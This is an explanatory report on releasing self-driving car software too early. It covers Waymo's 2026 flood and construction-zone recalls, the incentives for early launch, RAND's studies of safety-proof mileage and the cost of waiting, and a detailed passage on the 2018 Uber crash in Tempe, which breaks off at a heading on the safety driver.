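# Early release of AI decision-making in self-driving cars and robots, and how much failure the public tolerates

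## What it means to release a driving or robot system too early

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities, carmakers sell cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises, and a few companies have begun to sell humanoid robots for the home. All these machines depend on learned decision systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers.

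On 20 April 2026 an empty taxi run by Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Its software detected the water and slowed the car but kept driving. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), and nobody was hurt.

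Waymo then declared a defect in 3,791 vehicles in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards and investigates defects. Waymo described the fault narrowly, writing that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The filing began a recall, the formal correction of a safety defect, which for driving software often means an over-the-air update.

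Premature deployment is release to public roads, homes or workplaces before the developer has adequate evidence about how, and how often, the system fails. Whether a release is premature depends on the evidence available at the time. A fatal crash in the first month does not prove that a release was premature, because the company may have tested thoroughly and reasonably judged the failure rate acceptable. A company that releases a system with almost no evidence has deployed it prematurely even if nothing goes wrong for years. How much evidence is adequate is disputed, partly because serious crashes are so rare that proving safety through road driving alone can take hundreds of millions of miles.

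The San Antonio flood is a hard case by this test. Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, so it knew much about how often its cars crashed on average. It evidently knew less about floods on fast roads. But service in the city had begun in February, and WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo needed rescue from high water there on 4 April, so the company had a warning sixteen days before the car went into the creek. A company in effect releases its software again whenever it updates it, enters a new city or keeps the cars running after a warning, each time on whatever evidence it has by then.

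### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide driving into four steps. Perception uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify objects, their positions and speeds, and the surface the car can drive on. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns them into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this scheme, in which each module may mix conventional signal processing with machine learning. In San Antonio, perception seems to have worked, since the car registered the water and slowed. The mistake came in a later step, probably planning.

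Developers can train a model for any of these steps or train one to replace the separate steps altogether. In an end-to-end system, a trained model maps raw sensor data directly to driving commands. It learns by imitation, copying recorded driving, or by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and receiving numerical rewards and penalties. This approach addresses a weakness of building modules separately, which is that a perception module may score well on detection in ways that hardly help the planner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats this mismatch as the reason end-to-end driving emerged. But engineers can trace a failure to one part far more easily in a modular system, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out.

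Waymo combines the two. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts the company trains together. The model also produces explicit objects and road layouts, so a separate layer of onboard software can check each path the learned planner proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals are introducing risks by relying more on single end-to-end systems. He was talking about competitors, and Waymo's own checks did not keep the San Antonio car out of the water.

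Learning makes failures harder to foresee. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out what it will do, but a trained model has no such rules to read. Its behaviour in a situation unlike its training data depends on its numerical settings, and often the only way to find out what it will do is to put it in that situation. Engineers call rare and dangerous situations corner cases. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of corner cases and concluded that data from real roads is costly and risky to collect and still misses rare critical situations.

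Testing, like training, can miss rare situations. If a situation arises on average once in 10 million miles, a test of one million miles has about a 90 per cent chance of never meeting it, while a fleet that drives 200 million miles will meet it about twenty times. By its own count in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo passed 200 million miles in 2026. Because there are a great many such situations, a large fleet keeps encountering them.

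Simulation fills part of the gap. Of the studies that Shimanuki and colleagues reviewed, 87 proposed ways to find corner cases or generate them artificially. Simulation helps with cases that a person or a search program can construct, though Shimanuki and colleagues list realism among its limits.

Flooding is an obvious hazard, but Waymo missed a specific failure mode (a particular way in which a system goes wrong) in which the car detected the water on a fast road but responded too weakly. Another failure mode came to light in June 2026, when Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 instances of cars driving into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had passed ramp-closure signs on the way, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction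 zones*. A car can behave this way even when every component works. An international standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard, and *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists it among the foundations of safe design.

### Who drives, and who takes over

How much a failure matters depends on who is supposed to catch it. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 is ordinary driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system, called driver assistance here, does both while a human watches the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upward, the software performs the whole driving task while engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system. At Level 3, a person must still be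 ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system, the kind in robotaxis, operates within set limits and must reach a safe state without human help if something goes wrong. Level 5 removes the limits.

These levels describe the roles of the human and the system, not how well the car drives, so a Level 4 car may drive worse than a Level 2 car. Under SAE International's scheme, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. A company can therefore sell driver assistance on much weaker evidence than a driverless taxi would seem to require, because the human is supposed to catch what the software misses.

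During tests, companies put a safety driver in the vehicle to take over when the system errs, but the driver may not do so. Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, reported on a federal inquiry into 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas involving cars from Avride, an Uber partner. All 16 cars had a human monitor, but the records show an attempt to intervene in only one crash. In some of the other 15, another driver had turned into the robotaxi, so counting them all as failures by the monitors would be an overstatement. Still, the records give little reason to think that having a monitor can substitute for knowing how the system fails.

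A system's operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the places, speeds, weather and road types for which the company approves it. Tightening these limits is a quick way to deal with a newly found failure. Waymo first responded to the flood, on the same day, by using weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which its cars might meet high water on a fast road. This kept the cars away from more places but did not improve their driving, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall.

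When a driverless car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it can contact remote assistance staff. They look through its cameras and answer a question, such as whether an object in the lane is an empty bag that the car can drive over, but they do not steer. If the trip cannot continue, the car tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state. Depending on the design, the car may pull off the road or stop in its lane. Neither is safe everywhere, and the manoeuvre itself can cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

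### Why a company may launch before the public would want it to

Waiting for more evidence costs a company money every month, while part of the harm from releasing too early falls on other people. This matters even when nobody is reckless. A robotaxi company without passengers has large expenses and no fares, and several companies have lost patience or run out of money. Shimanuki and colleagues note that Argo AI, the joint venture of Ford and Volkswagen, shut down; Apple dropped its car project after years of investment; and Uber sold its self-driving division to focus on profitability.

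Companies that continue have to show investors progress, and a launch is an easy way to do that. Jacobs recounts in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors its robotaxis would reach half of the US population by the end of 2025. When that date passed, the fleet was still confined to Austin, and Tesla then promised seven more markets in the first half of 2026. Avride secured up to $375 million in investment commitments in 2025, the year its cars began carrying Uber's customers in Dallas. This doesn't prove that money set a launch date, but both companies had put themselves in a position where delay would cost them money.

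A company has more to lose by delaying release when its rivals are making progress. By early 2026, Waymo had opened its service in 10 US cities and planned to enter London, while Baidu's Apollo Go was operating in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). A company that arrives second may find that riders have already settled on a rival's app. All of the competitors might prefer that everyone test for another year, but each might still launch now because it cannot count on the others to wait.

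Waymo maintains that no amount of simulation, manual driving or work with test drivers can replace the experience a system gains from driving fully on its own. This claim serves Waymo's interests, since it has so many of those miles, but the flood and the construction zones support it. It means that some of the evidence that would justify a release exists only after the release. Waymo says it puts an improved version on the road only once its safety process confirms the "absence of unreasonable risk", which leaves open how much evidence an outsider would want to see first.

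Most people who share the road while a company collects this data have not agreed to take part. Unlike a passenger, a cyclist in the next lane did not choose to be involved, and after a crash receives only what an insurer or a court awards. Competitors can lose too, because continued accidents could erode trust in self-driving cars generally, as Shimanuki and colleagues warn. This loss of trust in other companies or products is called spillover, and the company that caused it bears only part of the harm. Leading companies also keep many of their safety methods secret to protect their advantage, so a rival may have to discover the same failure on its own.

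Companies bear some of the losses from releasing a system too early. Waymo at first believed it could fix its flood software without interrupting service, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). In May, after videos showed two of its cars in floodwater in Atlanta, it suspended rides in six cities. Service in San Antonio resumed in September, five months after the flooding there, as CultureMap San Antonio reported in *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Whether the prospect of such losses is enough to hold back a launch depends on how large they are.

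Suppose a company can launch in a city today or test for one more year, which would let it find and fix one dangerous flaw. Launching today would earn it $50 million, of which $20 million is profit from new rides and $30 million comes from customers it takes from a rival. Riders would gain $10 million in convenience. The flaw has a 20 per cent chance of causing a serious crash. A crash would cost the company $100 million, do $50 million of uncompensated harm to bystanders, and cost the rival $100 million as the public turns against driverless cars.

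| Invented figures, $ million | Effect of early launch | Added effect of a crash | Expected total at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | +50 | −100 | +30 |
| Riders | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Rival | −30 | −100 | −50 |
| Bystanders | 0 | −50 | −10 |
| Society as a whole | +30 | −250 | −20 |

The company launches because it expects to gain $30 million, even though society's expected loss is $20 million. If the chance of a crash is *p*, the company's expected gain in millions of dollars is 50 − 100*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 50 per cent. Society's expected gain is 30 − 250*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 12 per cent. Between those two thresholds, the company expects to profit from a launch that leaves the public worse off on average. Forcing it to compensate bystanders in full raises its loss from a crash to $150 million and lowers its threshold to 33 per cent. That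 is still far above 12 per cent because the company doesn't bear its rival's losses.

The example leaves out the value of what the company learns on the road. If a year of early driving prevented $25 million worth of later injuries, the social total would become slightly positive, and the launch would be worthwhile. The example also assumes that *p* is known. In a premature deployment nobody knows *p*, and the people who have to estimate it usually benefit from a low estimate.

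### Three questions to put to every case

When a developer releases a system with a failure mode, it may have had no practical way to find the problem, may not have looked for it, or may have known about it and released the system anyway. In the case of Waymo and floods, which of these applies is different for 4 April and 20 April.

Investors, executives, business partners and governments can all press a company to release a system by a certain date. A launch that followed a promise did not necessarily happen because of it. Internal documents, when an investigation or lawsuit has made them public, are better evidence of who pressed for release than timing is.

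After a failure, riders, buyers and regulators may lose trust in the company responsible, in its rivals as well, or in neither. People may also act quite differently the next time they need a taxi from how they answered pollsters after a crash.

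## Two RAND studies: how many miles prove safety, and what waiting costs

On American roads in 2013, one person died for every 92 million miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to travel at least 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower. A year later Kalra and another colleague estimated that holding driverless cars back until they were nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths. The two results are in tension because a regulator who insists on proof from that many miles of driving may have to wait a very long time for it.

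### From a death rate to a distance

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a true average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, so the chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. When *r* is tiny, this is almost exactly

P(no deaths in *n* miles) = exp(−*rn*)

which is also what the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, gives for a count of zero.

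To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *r*, a company must drive far enough with a clean record that a fleet with rate *r* would have had only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting exp(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = 2.996, so the distance *n* is about 3/*r*. The 95 per cent is the chance that a fleet with rate *r* would fail this test, not the probability that the cars are safe.

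The death rate for human driving in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so 3/*r* is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a fleet of 10,000 would need six weeks.

The rate has since risen. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites NHTSA's figure of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which lowers the required distance to 252 million miles because self-driving cars have a worse human record to match. NHTSA's early estimate for 2025 is 36,640 deaths, down from 39,254 in 2024. If Americans drove as far in both years, the 2025 rate is about 1.11 per 100 million miles and the distance rises to 270 million.

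Injuries and crashes happen far more often, so the same formulas give much shorter distances. The 2024 row below uses Kalra and Paddock's method with the newer rate. The other rows are theirs.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event, for 95% confidence | Miles to show a rate 20% below the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
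| Deaths, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million | 10 billion |
| Reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes, 2013 | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third column is a best case that even a good fleet will probably not achieve. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman said that even a death the day after the target is reached would raise the required distance. He guessed that nobody would really know whether the cars were safe until they had driven about a billion miles.

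The last column allows for deaths during the test driving. It gives the distance at which a fleet that is 20 per cent safer would have an 80 per cent chance of showing it, at 95 per cent confidence. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive the distance for deaths, about seven for injuries and about three for crashes. Smaller improvements take more miles to show. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer, the distance for deaths would be 215 billion miles, while for cars with half the human rate it is between one and two billion.

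Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. It was involved in 11 crashes, four of them serious enough to require a report to the California authorities. Human drivers would have had about two and a half reported crashes, on average, over the same distance. But a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have four or more about one time in four, so the record was too short to show whether the cars were more or less safe than human drivers.

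Waymo's 200 million miles are enough to judge injuries and crashes but fall short of the minimum for judging deaths. The death rate can be inferred from the injury rate only if driverless cars have the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers, and they may not. A car that rarely hits anything in city traffic could still make an unusual mistake at high speed.

The number of miles required also depends on the human benchmark, so a company with an interest in the result could choose a favourable one. Kalra and Paddock use 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. An earlier calculation by Smith, summarised in Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), used one crash-involved vehicle every 160,000 miles. Smith's benchmark required 725,000 crash-free miles at 99 per cent confidence, a stricter level than Kalra and Paddock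 used. At that level, their crash rate would require 2.4 million. Counting crashes that are never reported to the police would roughly double the human rate, to 382 per 100 million miles, according to one estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite.

### Why old miles lose their value

The formula treats *r* as fixed. Strigini (2025) noted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, that this assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Robotaxi companies change both all the time. Koopman objected in the same discussion that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience.

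This matters for a learned system because retraining it to stop at floodwater may also change how it behaves elsewhere. The miles driven before retraining are then partly evidence about a different system. They still count for something, since the brakes and sensors are the same and most of the behaviour hopefully is too. But the formula doesn't cover how much of the old record to carry over, so that remains a matter of judgement.

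Suppose a fleet of 10,000 cars receives new software every week and drives about 42 million miles on each version. At the 2024 human rate, that distance would produce half a death on average, so a version exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 61 per cent chance of causing no deaths that week. It would produce about 32 injuries at the human rate. People would probably notice a doubled injury rate within days, but the version would probably be replaced before anyone could detect a doubled death rate.

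A large total mileage can also include very few miles in the conditions a fleet will meet in new places or new weather. A fleet might have driven 250 million miles without a death, but only 1 per cent of them in heavy rain. By the rule of 3/*r*, those 2.5 million miles can exclude only a death rate above 120 per 100 million miles, about a hundred times the human average. If the company then moves into a city where it rains ten times as often, its overall record is very weak evidence of its safety in the rain, which is now a larger share of its driving. The San Antonio flood incident was a failure of this sort.

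Proving safety by driving is still impractical. RAND concluded that test-driving cannot show in any reasonable time that the cars are safer, and Ladkin (2025), replying to Koopman on the same mailing list, did not think the calculation was out of date. He noted that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had reached the same conclusion in aerospace almost 25 years earlier. He and Koopman disagree less than they seem to, because the problems Koopman raises make it even harder to prove safety this way.

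### What simulation and test tracks can add

Kalra and Paddock called for other methods alongside road driving, including simulation, staged scenarios and pilot studies. One can see what these contribute by splitting the death rate into situations:

*r* = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + *f*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *f* is how often a situation arises per mile, and *p* is the chance that the car kills someone when it does.

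Simulation is good at estimating *p* for situations that engineers know about. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 miles. A million simulated encounters without a death would put *p* below three in a million, and this situation's contribution to the death rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles. Meeting the same situation a million times on the road would take 10 billion miles. Engineers can also rerun all the simulations after every update, which partly solves the problem of expiring miles.

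This holds only if simulated pedestrians behave like real ones and simulated camera images include the glare and dirt that affect real cameras. On a closed track the car, its sensors and its brakes are real, but the tests are slow and somebody has to stage each one. Even a hundred runs without a failure only put the chance of failure below about 3 per cent. Track tests are therefore more useful for checking the simulator's accuracy than for measuring rare failures directly.

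Neither method reveals a situation that nobody thought to include. Yoshida and Koopman argue in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that companies cannot catch all such edge cases through road miles or simulation, and that new ones will keep appearing. They would rather have the car recognise when it cannot handle a situation, reach a temporarily safe state and call for human help. That seems right, though a learned system can fail to recognise an unfamiliar situation. Recognition alone may not be enough either, since the San Antonio car did recognise the water.

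So some uncertainty remains on the day of release. Strigini distinguishes between arguing in advance that a vehicle is safe enough for mass use and judging one that has been in mass use for a while. Accident statistics make the second judgment possible for airliners. Kalra wrote in 2016 that "widespread deployment will be the true test" for driverless cars, and worried that overly strict standards might prevent that deployment from ever happening.

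### The lives lost by waiting

Kalra and David Groves examined that worry in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Across 500 possible futures, they compared allowing driverless cars to be sold once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars. The user must supply assumptions about how much Americans will drive, how much safer ordinary cars will become, how quickly and how widely driverless cars will spread, whether they will make people travel more, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners will be able to upgrade old ones.

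Over about 15 years, the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, it saved more lives in every condition tested, often by more than half a million, according to passages from the study in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) includes two futures that differ in when self-driving cars go on sale. In the first, cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, and they account for 80 per cent of driving after 30 years, but they save only 580,000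 lives by 2070.

The gap of 520,000 has two causes. First, Kalra and Groves assume that a large fleet on the road improves faster than a small test fleet, because cars learn from driving. Second, replacing a nation's cars takes decades, so a late start delays the time when most driving is safe. The second cause probably matters more, because the cars that regulators hold back are only five years behind in quality but twenty years behind in reaching customers.

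The result is less surprising than its size suggests, because if a car is safer than a human on the day of release and only gets better, each mile it takes over from a person saves lives on average. Waiting can save more lives only if early release has harmful side effects, such as extra travel or early models that owners can't upgrade. For example, cars that are 10 per cent safer per mile save no lives overall if their convenience leads their owners to travel about 11 per cent further.

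Kalra's earlier study raises a more serious difficulty. The permissive policy requires somebody to know that the cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and by the 2016 formula it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show that for deaths. A regulator following this policy would therefore be relying on injury rates, simulations and the company's assurances, and might release cars that are 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers. If such cars did 1 per cent of American driving, they would cause around 40 additional deaths a year. In RAND's arithmetic those deaths are few compared with the tens of thousands the technology would later prevent annually, provided that the improvement does arrive, but the public may not accept them.

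RAND disclosed that while Kalra was working on the study, her husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company he had co-founded, and that he had earlier been an engineer on Google's car project. RAND states that neither he nor the companies had any influence on the report, which was peer reviewed.

### If an early crash stops everything

The model has no input for the public's reaction to a crash. A user could imitate a backlash by entering slower adoption, but in the basic comparison people keep buying the cars even after crashes. Kalra said a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt", with potentially the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the cars should be released when their safety was somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

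We can use RAND's two futures to estimate roughly how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that an early crash ends driverless cars for good. Early release then saves (1 − *q*) × 1.1 million lives on average. Waiting saves 580,000, if we generously assume that nearly perfect cars provoke no backlash. Early release is the better choice as long as *q* is below 47 per cent.

That is a high threshold, and a permanent end to the whole industry would be an extreme outcome. If the crash instead kept the cars off the road until 2040, when they returned nearly perfect, the total number of lives saved would be close to the 580,000 that waiting would have saved. A crash that ended only one company's programme would reduce the total by less, provided its rivals carried on. The case against waiting twenty years therefore remains fairly strong even with the possibility of a backlash.

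It is much less useful to a company deciding whether to launch this year or the year after next. If RAND's 520,000 lives are spread evenly over twenty years, each year of delay means 26,000 more deaths. Two years of further testing would mean 52,000, about 5 per cent of the 1.1 million. The delay would make up for those deaths if it reduced the chance of a permanent halt by about five percentage points. Nobody knows *q* well enough to say whether two years of testing would do that, but a reduction of that size is plausible. The study ends by suggesting that "a middle ground" of performance requirements may save the most lives.

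### Whether a good average is enough

Supporters of rapid deployment have become more confident since 2017 because they can now point to a real fleet. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, begins with the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when stalled Waymo cars made the news but the Americans who died that day in ordinary crashes did not. He puts the daily toll at about 115, while NHTSA's early estimate for 2025 implies about 100 a day. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that this double standard kills people by slowing the adoption of safer machines. He blames it on drivers who believe they are above average and so compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves.

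Slotkin's evidence is Waymo's crash record. He acknowledges that the record is the company's own but adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and says that, even if true, they do not apply to other companies. Slotkin also accepts that not all autonomous vehicles are the same, which matters for policy because a rule that speeds up release would do so for weaker companies too.

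The direct benefit so far is also small. At the 2024 national rate, human drivers covering 200 million miles would have been involved in two or three deaths, so even a perfect fleet of Waymo's size could have prevented only about that many. In the RAND model, driverless cars save large numbers of lives decades later, when they do most of the driving. Taking today's robotaxis off the road for a month to repair a known fault would directly lead to almost no additional deaths. It would lead to many more only if it delayed the large future fleet, and the repair might well speed that fleet's arrival by preventing a scandal.

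Koopman's main reply is that the average leaves out who is killed and how. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* he calls a reduction in net harm "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement. He imagines a world in which driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doubts that anyone would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

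The example is deliberately absurd. But even someone who cares only about the number of deaths, and so prefers 10,000 to 40,000, should want to know why the cars keep killing children in the same way, since such a specific pattern could presumably be fixed. Koopman calls such patterns risk hot spots. He includes cars that enter floodwater or block fire engines, which can endanger people without adding to the crash statistics. He also objects to a fleet that protects its passengers while shifting danger onto pedestrians, who gain nothing from the ride.

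He also questions the average itself. A new robotaxi with modern safety equipment, driving slowly on good roads, should do better than a national average that includes drunk drivers and twenty-year-old cars. If the fair comparison is a human death rate half as high, the minimum distance robotaxis must drive without a death doubles to about 500 million miles.

Koopman thinks that once self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers on average, their release should not wait for a still better average. But the cars must also meet separate requirements, and doing very well on one does not excuse failing another. These include obeying traffic law, driving defensively and not raising the risk to any identifiable group. Koopman and Widen add conformity with the industry's own safety standards.

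Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in traffic, wants automated vehicles to be much safer on average. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* reports that in June 2026 the group proposed that they be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full-scale commercial deployment. This matches RAND's strictest policy, 90 per cent safer. Demonstrating it for deaths alone would take about 2.5 billion miles without a fatality. A regulator who applied the rule literally to deaths would require something close to full-scale deployment before permitting it.

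Some of Koopman's requirements would be much quicker to check, because they concern common events. If regulators decided that a car may run a red light no more than once in 100,000 miles, driving 300,000 miles without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence that the car met the limit. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that far in five days, and could repeat the test after every update.

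## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

By March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had driven one 11.2-mile loop through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. On the evening of 18 March, a car on its second lap struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving car.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates American crashes and can recommend changes but not order them.

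The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own lidar, radars, cameras and software. The software did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as the safety driver.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing a road lit by streetlights at 9:58 p.m., about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. According to the car's data, the software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

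| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
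| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It needed at least two positions to work out how an object was moving, so after each change it treated Herzberg as a new object with no known movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software combined her recent movement with a typical goal for that kind of object. Vehicles and bicycles normally travel along a lane, so when the software classified her as either, it predicted that she would do the same. She was actually walking across the road.

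The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, since Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking. Even if it had, it would not have treated someone so far from a crosswalk as intending to cross. It could have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept that classification long enough.

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. The software now registered an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking. It then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The car had lost a few miles per hour only because of a planned right turn.

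The delay was one of several limits on braking. Uber had also capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and limited how quickly the braking could build up. After the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as these limits allowed if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 74 feet from Herzberg. Police tests put its full braking power on that road at 0.92 g, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet if the brakes took hold instantly, which real brakes do not. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's caps would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The software had already taken more than four seconds to recognise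 the danger.

### Why Uber made these choices

Most of these choices had a sensible purpose. Uber told investigators that it delayed emergency braking because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that wasn't there and might brake or swerve violently, which is uncomfortable and can be dangerous. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not link those collisions to false alarms, but they are a good reason to avoid braking without warning.

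The rules for predicting movement are also understandable. A car that expected everyone on the pavement to step into the road would brake constantly in a city, and most unidentified objects beside a road are probably stationary. Engineers may have designed the software to discard an object's history when it reclassified the object because they distrusted data gathered under the wrong label, though that is a guess.

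Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo both considered the factory system incompatible with Uber's. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation,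 restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Each choice was tolerable as long as another safeguard could make up for it. Poor tracking mattered less if the car could brake hard at the last moment, weak emergency braking mattered less if Volvo's system was still running, and switching off Volvo's system mattered less if the safety driver was alert. Once Uber had made all these choices, only the safety driver could protect a pedestrian whom the software failed to recognise in time. The NTSB found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it had replaced.

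Engineers had chosen the rules that erased the pedestrian's tracking history, delayed braking and ignored jaywalking. Somebody who read those rules together could have worked out, without a road test, that the car might fail to brake for a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing labels may well have come from a trained model, and nobody could have foreseen their exact sequence, but the unpredictability of machine learning does not by itself explain the crash.

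Uber also knew that people crossed there. It trained its safety drivers with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones. But Uber had not prepared its software to expect jaywalkers.

### What the safety driver was doing

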